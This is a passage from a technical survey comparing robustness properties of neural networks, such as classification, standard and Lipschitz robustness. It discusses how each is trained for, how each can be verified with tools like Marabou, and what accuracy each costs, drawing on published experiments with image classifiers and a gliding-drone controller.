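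Their loss adds a random Gaussian change to each training image x̂ to get x′, and penalises

max(0, ‖φ(x′) − φ(x̂)‖² − L²‖x′ − x̂‖²)

where φ is the embedding. This is the LR hinge with squared distances, and the reference point is the network's own output. They trained embeddings with and without this term, keeping the architecture, data and number of epochs the same. On top of each they put three final classifiers: a linear layer, a support vector machine, and a prototype classifier called GLVQ, which picks the class whose learned example is nearest.

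On MNIST, the prototype classifier with the Lipschitz-trained embedding kept about 52.9% accuracy under a PGD attack with ε = 0.2, while the accuracy of all the models without the Lipschitz term essentially collapsed. An attack on the predicted class tests CR, so training with an LR-type loss improved CR in this experiment, and output scaling can't explain the improvement. The linear classifier was trained jointly with the embedding, and the other two classifiers were trained afterwards on the frozen embedding, so one can compare embeddings using the same type of classifier as well as different classifiers on the same embedding.

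The result is surprising because random noise is a poor way to find LR violations. In 784 dimensions, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel almost always has an L2 length close to 28σ, so the training checks the slope at practically one distance. The noise also rarely points in the worst direction. If a linear embedding stretched a single direction by ten times the permitted L and ignored all others, only about 0.5% of the samples would reveal a violation. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the true constant will be higher than L and describe their robustness as empirical, without a certificate. The training may work because drawing new noise for every batch gives it many chances to hit a steep direction.

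They also note that a smaller L doesn't necessarily give a larger safe radius. Tightening the limit on L also pulls the embedded images closer together, so r shrinks too. This is the output-size problem again, and the safe radius grows only if r shrinks more slowly than L.

None of the six models was trained adversarially, so the experiment doesn't show whether Lipschitz training protects predictions better than this standard method. The CIFAR-10 experiment by Roth and colleagues, which penalized local slopes, comes closer to that comparison, but it didn't test for LR or SR.

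The largest recent comparison of constraint losses, by Flinkow and colleagues in 2026, trained separate networks for CR and for SCR on logits, but tested each only on its own property. On Fashion-MNIST, with ε = 0.2 for both, Marabou proved SCR for 99.0% of images on the SCR network trained with QLL, and CR for 23.2% on the CR network trained with QLL. Checking the SCR networks for CR would take no further training and would show directly whether a high logit for the correct class helps keep the prediction from changing.

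### What a fair comparison would hold equal

The training limits should match before the networks are compared. If the Lipschitz network trains with ε = 0.1 and L = 10, the SR network should train with δ = 1, so that both properties allow the same output change at the edge of the ball. Both should compare f(x′) with f(x̂), using the same norms. No value of η corresponds exactly to a given δ, because SCR limits a score rather than a change in output. One can instead train each type of network at several thresholds and compare networks with the same accuracy on clean images, as Roth and colleagues did.

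Comparisons need a separate control for output size. The simplest is an ordinarily trained network with a rescaled last layer, which any robustness training should outperform on more than SR. Another option is to divide output changes by the margin at x̂, which removes the effect of scale for images the network classifies correctly. Output scale also interacts with the prediction loss. *LiST* (2026) describes recent work on Lipschitz-constrained networks that adds a temperature, a factor that rescales the logits inside the loss. The paper makes explicit how this factor affects the Lipschitz constant. Two networks with the same nominal L but different temperatures are therefore under different constraints.

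The constraint losses should also have equal influence on the network's parameters. A fixed β = 0.2 doesn't ensure this, but the gradient-balancing rule that Flinkow and colleagues used in 2026 comes closer. In 2023, Flinkow and colleagues tried 15 weights for each logic and found that a poor choice could make logics expected to do badly beat those expected to do best. The results rose and fell irregularly as the weight changed, and short runs didn't reliably predict long ones.

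Each test should use a search designed for the property under test, which for LR includes points well inside the ball, and the same searches should be used on every network. Each test should also cover more than one radius. In the 2026 experiments, Flinkow and colleagues trained MNIST networks for SCR at ε = 0.1. At half that radius, Marabou proved the property for 95.6% of images with DL2 and 100% with QLL, which makes the two methods look nearly equal. At the full radius, it proved the property for 24.2% with DL2 and 93.4% with QLL.

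Finally, the results should include the share of images that pass, along with the largest output change and the largest ratio of output change to input change found around each image. LR did not hold around any image in the networks that Casadio and colleagues verified, so the pass rate can't show whether LR training reduced that ratio from 1,000 to 11 or left it unchanged.

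## Can each property be proved after training?

For small networks, a verifier can prove CR, SCR and SR around an image. LR is much harder to check this way, but it is the easiest of the four properties to build into a network from the start.

### What the verifier has to encode

A verifier searches for a counterexample. In the standard set-up that Casadio and colleagues describe, the user gives one condition on the input and another on the output, and the verifier looks for an input that meets both. Here the conditions are that x′ lies in the ε-ball and that the property fails.

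ReLU units make this difficult. If a unit's input has the same sign everywhere in the ball, the unit is stable and the verifier can treat it as linear. An unstable unit needs two cases, so n unstable units can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues) describes how current verifiers handle this. The verifiers first compute rough upper and lower bounds for every unit. If the bounds don't settle the property, they solve a simplified version of the problem. If that is also inconclusive, they split an unstable unit into its two cases and repeat the process for each.

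With ten classes and L∞ distances, the four properties lead to these searches:

| Property | Counterexample | Linear searches needed |
|---|---|---|
| CR | Another class scores at least as high as c | 9, one per rival |
| SCR on logits | z_c is at most η | 1 |
| SR | Some logit is more than δ above or below its value at x̂ | 20, two per logit |
| LR | Some logit has changed by more than L times the largest pixel change | 20, each with an extra variable |

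For CR, the verifier only compares outputs with each other. For SR, it compares them with f(x̂), which is constant because x̂ is fixed, so the search needs only one copy of the network. Measuring the output change in L2 would make the condition quadratic, which a solver for linear constraints can't handle directly.

The limit in LR varies with x′, so the condition involves inputs and outputs together. When distance is measured in L∞, the condition can still be written with linear constraints. We can add a variable t, require every pixel change to lie between −t and t, and search for a logit that has risen or fallen by more than Lt. Any solution violates LR, because t is at least as large as the largest pixel change. But a tool that keeps input and output conditions separate can't compare the logit change with Lt.

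### Why the Lipschitz proofs all failed

Casadio and colleagues checked 200 test images on each of eight small networks, four per dataset, and proved LR for none of them. Their results for SR help to explain why:

| Training | SR proved, Fashion-MNIST | SR proved, GTSRB | LR proved, both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| SCR | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SR | 65.8% | 24.0% | 0% |
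| LR | 100% | 97.0% | 0% |

Wherever SR fails, the output has changed by more than 10 within a distance of 0.1, a ratio above 100. The LR limit was 10, so LR must fail there too. If the SR failures were real counterexamples and not timeouts, true violations account for nearly all the LR failures in the ordinary and SCR-trained networks, and for about a third of those in the SR-trained network on Fashion-MNIST and three quarters on GTSRB.

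This argument is of almost no use for the LR-trained networks, because SR nearly always held for them, but their CR results give some indirect evidence. If LR had held with L = 10, no logit could have moved by more than 1, and every correctly classified image with a margin above 2 would have satisfied CR. CR held for only 34% of images on Fashion-MNIST and 4.5% on GTSRB. Unless the margins were unusually small, the LR-trained networks must also have violated LR around many images.

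Numerical tolerance could produce the same zeros. At x′ = x̂, the output change and the LR allowance are both zero. LR permits equality, so x̂ is not a counterexample. Linear solvers generally can't enforce a strict inequality, though. If the solver searches for an output change at least L times the input change, it can return x̂ itself, even for a network whose output never changes. Slightly further from x̂, the output change and the allowance can still both be smaller than the solver's rounding tolerance. SR doesn't have this problem, because its limit of 10 is the same everywhere in the ball.

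Casadio and colleagues concluded that proving LR is not yet feasible for solvers such as Marabou. They don't report timeouts separately from counterexamples, so we can't tell from their figures whether the solver ran out of time. Timeouts alone seem unlikely to explain the LR results, because all eight networks had only 30 hidden units and the same solver proved SR for at least 97% of images on the two LR-trained networks.

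The evidence therefore suggests true violations for most of the networks, but is inconclusive for the LR-trained ones. In the attack experiments, only the LR-trained Fashion-MNIST network resisted LR attacks at all, but it had 100 hidden units and the attack was probably weak.

A simple calculation could have settled many of these cases. A ReLU network is linear close to x̂, unless x̂ lies exactly where a unit switches on or off. The largest ratio there is the sum of one logit's absolute derivatives over all the pixels, for the logit with the largest sum. If this ratio exceeds 10, LR fails. On Fashion-MNIST, L = 10 allows an average absolute derivative of only 0.013 per pixel, and on GTSRB, whose images have 2,304 pixels, only 0.004. The check takes one backpropagation per class. For images that pass it, the verifier could skip a small region around x̂, which avoids the tolerance problem.

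### A substitute for Lipschitz robustness in a glider controller

Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, faced the same encoding problem with a controller for the gliding drone described earlier. They trained for LR by adding the largest ratio of output change to input change that PGD found to the prediction loss. For the proof, they used Marabou through Vehicle. They could not include the input distance in the formula, so they replaced LR with a fixed limit on the output change:

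‖f(x′) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L*/ε

Here L* is the chosen Lipschitz constant. They also could not call the network twice in one property, so they placed two copies side by side in one file and gave the perturbed input to the second copy.

The formula's threshold of L*/ε is wrong if the aim is to approximate LR, because LR with constant L* limits the output change to L* · ε. With ε = 0.001 and L* = 0.0001, the correct limit is 0.0000001, but the formula allows 0.1, a million times more. The formula's limit also loosens as the ball shrinks, when it should tighten. Kessler and colleagues acknowledge that their property is weaker than LR, and they are right that any counterexample to it also violates LR. But a proof of their property establishes very little about LR.

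The printed code uses the same threshold. Grouping the results by its value gives this table:

| L*/ε | ε | Proved, ordinary training | Proved, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 96.1% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | Timed out | 92.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 17.0% | 23.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | Timed out | 13.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | Timed out | 0% |

In every other setting, the threshold was at least 1, which appears to be the full range of the normalised output, and all the data points passed.

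The proof rate depends mainly on the threshold and hardly on ε. With ordinary training and a threshold of 0.1, the rate rises when the ball becomes ten times wider. That is impossible for the same data points, because the larger ball contains the smaller one, so the two rates probably cover different points.

The slopes implied by the failures are also hard to believe. To fail at ε = 0.0001 with a threshold of 0.1, a network with just 11 hidden units would need a slope above 1,000. The printed code suggests another explanation, because it compares the perturbed output with the value recorded in the training data instead of with f(x̂). A data point can therefore fail because the network's original prediction was inaccurate. The code also omits the absolute value, so it only checks whether the output falls too far below the recorded value. If the experiments used this code, the small advantage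 of adversarial training may reflect a better fit to the data and not greater robustness.

Marabou could handle linear relations between inputs. Kessler and colleagues used it to check that the controller always pitches the drone down when it is far enough above its intended path, a condition that combines two position coordinates. The property held only for distances of at least 46 with ordinary training, 30 with adversarial or DL2 training, and 27 with a fuzzy logic, all too large to be of practical use. Timeouts also limited the robustness tests, even though the networks were tiny.

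### The gap between surviving an attack and having a proof

CR is easier to encode. In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues used Marabou to check it on networks trained with seven logics. They deliberately kept these networks small, with two convolutional layers of 4 and 8 channels followed by two fully connected layers. Verification still took almost nine days of computing time with a limit of 30 seconds per image, compared with under four days for training.

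For MNIST with ε = 0.2, they report these averages over five training runs:

| Training | No violation under attack with own logic | No violation under QLL attack | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DL2 | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| Gödel (fuzzy) | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.4% |
| STL | 68.5% | 8.2% | 0% | 4.0% |
| QLL | 67.7% | 67.8% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

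The share of images on which an attack finds no violation is an upper bound on how often CR holds, and the share proved to satisfy CR is a lower bound. The true rate should therefore lie between 46.0% and 67.8% for QLL and between 10.4% and 23.1% for DL2, though these ranges are approximate because the proofs cover only a random subset of the test images. The Gödel network looks the most robust under the attack that uses its own training logic, but Marabou found a violation for 99.6% of the images it checked.

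Some of the images Marabou left undecided probably have violations that the QLL attack could find, because the attack found violations for 32.2% of images on the QLL networks, while Marabou found them for only 24.0%. Running the attack first would have settled those cases and left more time for the others.

The QLL proof rate of 46.0% has a standard deviation of 23.2 percentage points across training runs, but the share of images that survive the attack varies by only 4.0 points. This suggests that the networks were similarly robust but differed greatly in how hard they were to verify. The results at half the training radius (ε = 0.1) support this. For QLL, Marabou left only 0.8% of images undecided and proved CR for 88.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The proof rates at this radius were 38.6% for DL2, 1.4% for STL and 0% for the fuzzy logics.

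SCR on logits was much easier to prove, but Flinkow and colleagues trained and tested it on MNIST with ε = 0.1, half the radius they used for CR. Marabou proved it for 93.4% of images after training with either QLL or STL, compared with 2.0% after ordinary training. It left the other 6.6% undecided and found no violations. The DL2 networks also scored 100% under their own attack, but Marabou proved SCR for only 24.2% of images, so networks with perfect attack scores can have very different proof rates.

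The smoothness of the logic may affect how easily the networks can be verified. In a further experiment, on the constraint separating clothing from footwear, QLL networks trained with p = 1 and p = 5 both survived about 99% of attacks. Marabou proved the constraint for 97.4% of images with p = 1 and 87.2% with p = 5, and most of the difference came from cases Marabou left undecided. Results varied enough between runs that the difference may be partly due to chance.

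### How standard adversarial training compares

Flinkow and colleagues compared QLL only with other logics and with ordinary training, so we can't tell from these figures whether QLL makes a network easier to verify than standard adversarial training does.

Liu and colleagues provide a partial comparison. They trained MNIST networks with ε = 0.3 and checked CR at several radii with α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier. At ε = 0.2, their results for networks with about 160,000 and 1.9 million weights were:

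| Training | Small network, accuracy under PGD | Small network, proved | Large network, accuracy under PGD | Large network, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 91.8% | 86.7% | 95.5% | 0.2% |
| TRADES | 95.7% | 89.5% | 96.1% | 2.3% |
| Neuron consistency | 95.6% | 92.2% | 96.0% | 46.3% |
| Adversarial training with neuron consistency | 81.9% | 76.7% | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Proofs succeeded for 86.7% of images on the small network after adversarial training, compared with 46.0% for QLL. But the two experiments used different networks and verifiers. Liu and colleagues also trained at a larger radius than the one they tested and allowed 120 seconds per image, compared with 30 in the QLL experiment. Because of these differences, the lower rate doesn't show that QLL is worse than adversarial training, but it gives no evidence that QLL is better.

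For the large adversarially trained network, PGD failed to change the prediction for 95.5% of images, but the verifier could prove CR for only 0.2%. The average search took 113 of the available 120 seconds, so most of the other cases must have timed out. The low proof rate was therefore mainly due to the solver, whereas Marabou's checks of the Gödel network found real violations.

The neuron-consistency method is meant to make verification easier by keeping ReLU units stable. PGD searches for an input x′ whose hidden-layer responses differ most from those for x̂, and training then penalises the difference. For hidden layers, the method compares the directions of the two vectors of unit inputs. For the output, it uses the KL divergence between the two probability distributions, the same SR-type penalty that TRADES uses.

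TRADES alone gave a proof for only 2.3% of images on the large network, so the penalty on hidden layers probably accounts for most of the improvement to 46.3%. At this radius, the share of stable units rose from 17.2% to 68.7%. The method made CR much easier to prove but hardly changed accuracy under PGD. Combining the method with adversarial training helped the large network even more but made the small one worse.

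### Training on a bound instead of an attack

Certified training uses a bound from a simple verifier as the training loss. The usual version is interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates a range for every unit in the network. If the inputs to a linear layer with weights W and biases b have ranges m ± r, the outputs have ranges (Wm + b) ± |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU replaces any negative end of a range with 0.

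At the last layer, the method takes the lowest possible logit for the correct class and the highest possible logit for every other class. Suppose the correct class's logit lies in [2, 3] and the other two lie in [0, 1] and [−1, 0.5]. The worst combination is (2, 1, 0.5), which has a cross-entropy of 0.46. This is below log 2 (about 0.69), which proves CR. Training then reduces this cross-entropy with ordinary gradient descent.

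PGD finds a loss no higher than the true worst case, so adversarial training can miss violations. IBP finds a loss no lower than the true worst case, so it can penalise violations that don't exist. Suppose two units both compute max(0, x) for x between −0.1 and 0.1, and the output is their difference. The output is always 0, but IBP treats the two units as independent and gives a range from −0.1 to 0.1. These errors build up across layers, so IBP training has to favour weights that keep the ranges narrow.

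The same ranges can prove SCR and SR. SCR on logits holds if the lower end of the correct class's range is above η, and SR holds in L∞ if each output's range lies within δ of that output's value in f(x̂). LR needs a different calculation, because a range for the whole ball doesn't show how the output changes close to x̂.

Liu and colleagues argue that IBP training is slow and can suffer from exploding or vanishing gradients, and they present neuron consistency as a lighter alternative. Neither they nor Flinkow and colleagues in 2026 included IBP in their experimental comparisons, so the recent improvements in proof rates for CR are relative to methods that did not optimise a certified bound.

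### Bounding the slope around one image

One can prove LR by bounding the network's derivatives throughout the ball. If every slope in the ball is at most L, LR holds, because the straight line from x̂ to x′ stays inside the ball. This method also avoids the tolerance problem near x̂ because it never compares two quantities that both shrink to zero.

In a ReLU network, each unit contributes a slope of either 0 or 1. Stable units have a known slope, and for unstable ones the calculation has to allow both. Take this network with one input:

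f(x) = 3 · max(0, x + 1) − 2 · max(0, x)

For x between −0.1 and 0.1, the first unit is always on and the second may be on or off. The slope is therefore 3 or 1, and LR holds with L = 3. Multiplying the norms of the two layers, which ignores where the units switch, gives a bound of 5.1.

Hein and Andriushchenko used this general approach to derive local bounds for networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, RecurJac bounds the derivatives layer by layer, and LipMIP finds the exact local Lipschitz constant with mixed-integer programming, which is practical only for small networks. For L∞ distances, summing the largest possible absolute derivatives of a logit with respect to each pixel gives a valid L for that logit.

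A tool of this kind would have been more informative than a pass-or-fail test in the experiment by Casadio and colleagues. Bounds of 12 and 500 around an image both fail to prove LR with L = 10, but they come from very different networks. The bound may be higher than the true value, so a bound of 12 does not show that LR fails.

### Networks with a built-in slope limit

The alternative is to control the slope before training begins. This approach starts from the bound described earlier, the product of the layers' operator norms. In L2, a layer's operator norm is its spectral norm, the largest singular value of its weight matrix. The product can be far above the network's true maximum slope because the layers may stretch different directions. If one layer multiplies two numbers by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10, the product of the norms is 100, but the two layers together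 leave both numbers unchanged.

Brau and colleagues review networks in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the product is also at most 1. They distinguish three ways of enforcing this:

- **Regularisation** adds a penalty such as ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss, which is zero when the matrix W preserves all distances. The prediction loss pulls against the penalty, so the final matrix may still exceed the limit.
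- **Parameterisation** trains an unrestricted matrix and converts it into an allowed one before each use. For example, one can divide it by its spectral norm, or use the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which always preserves distances.
- **Manifold optimisation** starts with a matrix that preserves distances and adjusts every training step so that the matrix continues to do so.

A related approach takes an ordinary training step and then projects the weights back onto the allowed set, much as PGD projects a perturbed input back onto the ball around the original input.

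*Robust Image Classification with 1-Lipschitz Networks* (Prach, 2025) describes a way to rescale a matrix P without iteration so that its spectral norm is at most 1. The method divides each column of P by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in the matching row of PᵀP. Prach proves that this bound always holds. For example, the matrix P with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has a spectral norm of 1.62. The rows of PᵀP are (1, 1) and (1, 2), with sums of 2 and 3. Dividing the columns of P by √2 and √3 gives rows of (0.71, 0.58) and (0, 0.58), with a spectral norm of exactly 1. For other matrices, the result may be below 1.

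The ReLU activation meets the limit but discards negative values, so differences between inputs can shrink from layer to layer. Many of these networks instead sort their values in pairs, which keeps every value. Brau and colleagues point out that ReLU networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can also approximate every 1-Lipschitz function that has a single output.

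Such a network satisfies LR with L = 1 around every input, before and after training, so no verifier is needed. It therefore also satisfies SR with δ = ε. CR also requires a margin above √2ε at the image, which can be checked with a single pass through the network. Before training, the margins will generally be too small to certify useful predictions.

Training therefore has to enlarge the margins. One loss subtracts a target offset from the correct logit, divides all the logits by a temperature t, computes cross-entropy, and multiplies the result by t. With ten classes, an image whose correct logit exceeds every other logit by exactly the offset has a loss of 2.30 at t = 1 and 0.14 at t = 1/16. A low temperature thus largely removes the incentive to enlarge margins that have reached the target, which leaves more of the training signal for images that haven't reached it.

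Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has the larger margin, 10.2, but its slope is so steep that an L2 perturbation of about 0.07 changes the prediction. The 1-Lipschitz network has a smaller margin, but its prediction is guaranteed not to change under L2 perturbations of up to 0.24.

Prach reports that these networks still have much lower certified accuracy than one would expect on simple image datasets, and identifies the amount of training data as a major limitation based on experiments. Brau and colleagues report that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set raises certified accuracy by about 5%, and that generated images have raised it by as much as 8% in some experiments. They also cite an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 74% accuracy under attack, but that figure isn't certified and shouldn't be compared with certified accuracy.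 They know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

The implementation also has to maintain the limit exactly. Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too small. If this leaves each layer with a norm of 1.05 instead of 1, the bound for 20 layers rises to 2.65, and a certificate still calculated with a bound of 1 will give a radius 2.65 times as large as the theorem allows. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the norm from above. Some recent networks use low-precision arithmetic to save computing time, and a valid certificate has to account for the rounding errors.

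Most of these guarantees use L2, whereas the verification experiments above use L∞. An L2 certificate would need a radius of 28 × 0.2 = 5.6 to prove CR on MNIST for L∞ changes of 0.2. An L2 ball of that size contains images with 31 pixels changed from black to white, which is enough to turn some digits into others. An L2 slope limit is therefore a poor way to prove the CR property that Flinkow and colleagues tested. A verifier or an L∞ bound is more suitable.

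A network can easily be designed to meet the LR target that Casadio and colleagues set, even after allowing for the change of norm. On Fashion-MNIST, an L2 constant of 0.357 guarantees an L∞ constant of 28 × 0.357, or about 10. Multiplying the outputs of any classifier that is 1-Lipschitz in L2 by 0.357 would therefore satisfy LR around all 200 test images without changing any predictions. The margins would shrink by the same factor, so CR would not improve.

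Randomised smoothing offers a similar guarantee for networks without a built-in limit. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the class that the network predicts most often. If the two most frequent classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂ under this noise, the prediction cannot change within an L2 distance of

(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂))

where Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.32. Brau and colleagues explain that this is a Lipschitz certificate as well, because Ψ⁻¹ of each smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. The guarantee applies to the majority vote and not to the original network. In practice one has to estimate the probabilities from samples, often thousands per image, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

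## What does each property cost, and what does it assume about the task?

A constant network, which returns the same scores for every input, is useless but satisfies SR for every δ and LR for every L. However, it satisfies CR only around the images it classifies correctly, which are a tenth of the total when there are ten equally common classes.

### Meeting a target by shrinking the output

Dividing every logit by ten is a milder version of the same trick. As with the rescaled networks described earlier, this makes SR and LR ten times easier to meet but doesn't change CR. It doesn't change the certified radius either, because the margin and the Lipschitz constant in Brau and colleagues' formula shrink by the same factor.

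Strong classification robustness (SCR) becomes harder to satisfy when the logits shrink. Logits of (3, 2, 1.5) give the first class a probability of 0.63, but dividing them by ten lowers that probability to 0.36, which is below the usual threshold of 0.52.

In training, the prediction loss works against this shrinking, because small logits mean unconfident predictions and a high cross-entropy. Suppose a two-class network has logits (z, −z), with z = 5 at x̂ and z = 1 at x′, and trains for SR with δ = 1 and β = 0.2. Multiplying all its logits by s gives these losses:

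| s | Cross-entropy at x̂ | Weighted SR loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.079 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0 (constant) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The total is lowest at s = 0.25, where SR begins to hold. The prediction loss therefore rules out the constant network, but shrinking the logits to a quarter of their original size still lowers the total, and it satisfies SR without moving the class boundary.

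### What a slope limit costs a classifier

The same rescaling shows that a slope limit alone does not reduce the accuracy a classifier can reach. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out that if a network has a Lipschitz constant of L, dividing its outputs by L gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same predictions and the same resistance to attack. The class boundary can be arbitrarily jagged, because a classifier can score each input by its distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, and the slope of that function never exceeds 1. To test how much such networks can fit, Béthune and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, and it reached 99.96% accuracy on those labels.

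In regression, unlike classification, dividing the outputs by L would change the answers. If the target changes quickly with the input, a network with a low Lipschitz bound can't fit it accurately.

1-Lipschitz classifiers have a reputation for poor accuracy, which Béthune and colleagues attribute partly to the loss. In a 1-Lipschitz network with a single output, an image at distance 0.5 from the boundary has a score of at most 0.5. Cross-entropy with a scale factor τ on the score is then at least log(1 + exp(−0.5τ)), which is 0.47 for τ = 1 and 0.0003 for τ = 16. (They call τ a temperature, but it multiplies the scores, whereas the temperature in the loss described earlier for 1-Lipschitz networks divides them.) With the default τ = 1, even a correctly classified image keeps a high loss, and the network can reduce the average by widening margins on easy images while doing worse on difficult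 ones.

When τ is very small, minimising cross-entropy amounts to maximising the average certificate, with misclassified images counted as negative. The paper constructs two non-overlapping classes for which the function that maximises this average still misclassifies nearly half the inputs. When τ is large, the network regains the accuracy of an ordinary network but also has its small margins. With well-chosen loss settings, a small 1-Lipschitz network with about 400,000 weights reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

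An unconstrained network can lower its cross-entropy indefinitely by enlarging its outputs, and Béthune and colleagues prove that its Lipschitz constant must grow without limit if the loss approaches zero. They saw this growth begin on MNIST, where the spectral norm of the weights increased fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed around 99%.

### What a certified radius costs

The main difficulty is getting large margins on new images while keeping the slope low. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained one 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10 with different losses. One loss gave 93.2% accuracy, comparable to an ordinary convolutional network. Another gave 61.7% certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly under any L2 change of up to 36/255. That radius is small, equivalent to changing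 one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps.

The networks had enough capacity to do better. Another 1-Lipschitz network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, even at a radius of 1, but did much worse on test images, so the difficulty is in generalising.

Prach and Lampert explain how this can happen with an artificial task. Each input has many coordinates equal to +1 or −1, and an arbitrary lookup table assigns a label to every combination of them. One more coordinate holds the label multiplied by a tiny number. An ordinary classifier can classify every input correctly by reading that last coordinate. A robust classifier has to learn the table instead, because a tiny perturbation can set the last coordinate to zero. The table doubles in size with every added ±1 coordinate, and a training set of realistic size covers only a fraction of it, so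 no learning method can find the perfectly robust classifier that exists for this task from the available data.

CIFAR-10 has a similar but weaker structure. Its images can be split into principal components, ordered by how much the images vary along each. Removing the first 512 of the 3,072 components leaves about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy on what remained. The first 16 components contain 72% of the variance, but an ordinary network using only those reached 43% accuracy on test images. Much of the useful information is therefore in directions along which the images vary so little that a small perturbation can erase it.

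The best recent results show how far size and data can reduce the cost. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained 1-Lipschitz networks with up to two billion weights. All radii here are in L2:

| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 256 million weights | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 512 million weights, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% | – |
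| CIFAR-100, 512 million weights, with generated images | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% | – |
| ImageNet, trained for a small radius | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for a large radius | 41.0% | – | – | 22.4% |

The two ImageNet networks have the same architecture, size and slope limit, but they were trained for different radii. The one trained for the larger radius has 16 points lower ordinary accuracy. This is good evidence that the loss of accuracy comes from the margins a task requires, not from the value of L. Hu and colleagues found that, without generated images, making the network even larger raised ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, which fits the explanation that data is the limiting factor.

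### The accuracy cost of SR training on MNIST

The 2025 experiments by Flinkow and colleagues measured what property-driven training costs for SR on a classifier and LR on a controller. For the classifier, they trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, measuring both distances in L∞:

| Measure | Ordinary training | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.30% | 96.96% | 86.27% |
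| SR on random samples | 85.64% | 98.08% | 99.15% |
| SR under attack | 0.49% | 92.38% | 92.18% |

DL2 raised survival under attack from almost nothing to 92% but lost 2.3 points of accuracy, making about four times as many mistakes as ordinary training. The fuzzy logic lost 13 points, making nearly twenty times as many mistakes as ordinary training, and survived no more attacks than DL2. Both used the same property, so the 10.7-point gap in accuracy must come from the training. The algorithm that balances the two losses may have settled on a different balance for each. For each network, the table gives results from whichever of the last ten epochs had the highest product of the three measures, with no spread across runs.

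A network can satisfy SR without losing any accuracy. If we divided the ordinary network's logits by a large enough number, it would satisfy SR around every image and keep its accuracy of 99.30%. But its probabilities would all be close to 10%, so its margins would be tiny and we couldn't tell from SR whether the prediction can change. The accuracy lost in training comes from satisfying SR while remaining reasonably confident. The experiment doesn't report the margins or the CR results, and we would need one of them to tell a useful network from one whose probabilities are nearly uniform.

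### The cost of LR for a controller

Flinkow and colleagues trained the gliding drone's controller for four separate requirements. Errors are root-mean-square differences from the commands in the test data, in units of 0.0001:

| Requirement | Error: ordinary, DL2, fuzzy | No violation under attack: ordinary, DL2, fuzzy |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch down when far above the path | 3.6, 6.6, 6.9 | 34.4%, 98.4%, 98.4% |
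| Keep the output moderate when near the path at a suitable pitch | 3.6, 10.4, 10.8–11.2 | 0%, 95.3%, 82.8–85.9% |
| Pitch up when just above the path and diving fast | 3.6, 12.3, 11.6 | 0%, 95.3%, 92.2% |
| LR with L = 0.3 when near the path | 3.6, 18.5, 21.7 | 0%, 71.9%, 93.8% |

LR increased the error more than any other requirement, fivefold with DL2 and sixfold with the fuzzy logic. If the errors are in the same units as the output, whose range is 0.012 wide, they rose from 3% of the range to 15% and 18%. A constant controller that always chose the middle of the range would satisfy LR perfectly, and its error would be 29% if the correct commands were spread evenly over the range. The LR-trained controllers have moved a good part of the way towards that constant controller.

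Every percentage in this experiment is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that each was calculated from 64 data points. The gap between 71.9% and 93.8% would then be 14 data points, which is large enough to take seriously, but a gap of three percentage points would be only two data points.

A larger error doesn't necessarily mean worse flying, because the error measures how closely the network imitates the conventional, hand-tuned controller that produced the training data. Kessler and colleagues note that pitching up during a fast dive is desirable but absent from the data, so a network must depart from the data to learn it. In their analysis of the whole flight, a controller trained to reduce its steepest slope stayed within the target distance of the path after 20 seconds, while an ordinarily trained one didn't. They caution that the two networks may also have differed in how well they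 fitted the data, and suggest comparing controllers with equal fit.

For regression, one can calculate part of the cost before training. Suppose two data points are a distance d apart, within ε of each other, and their correct outputs differ by Δ. Under LR, the network's outputs there can differ by at most Ld. Its error on at least one of the two points must then be

(Δ − Ld) / 2

or more, whenever Δ is larger than Ld. Under SR, δ takes the place of Ld. If many pairs in the data give a large value, the requirement conflicts with the task and no training method will satisfy both.

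### Does a class boundary run through the ball?

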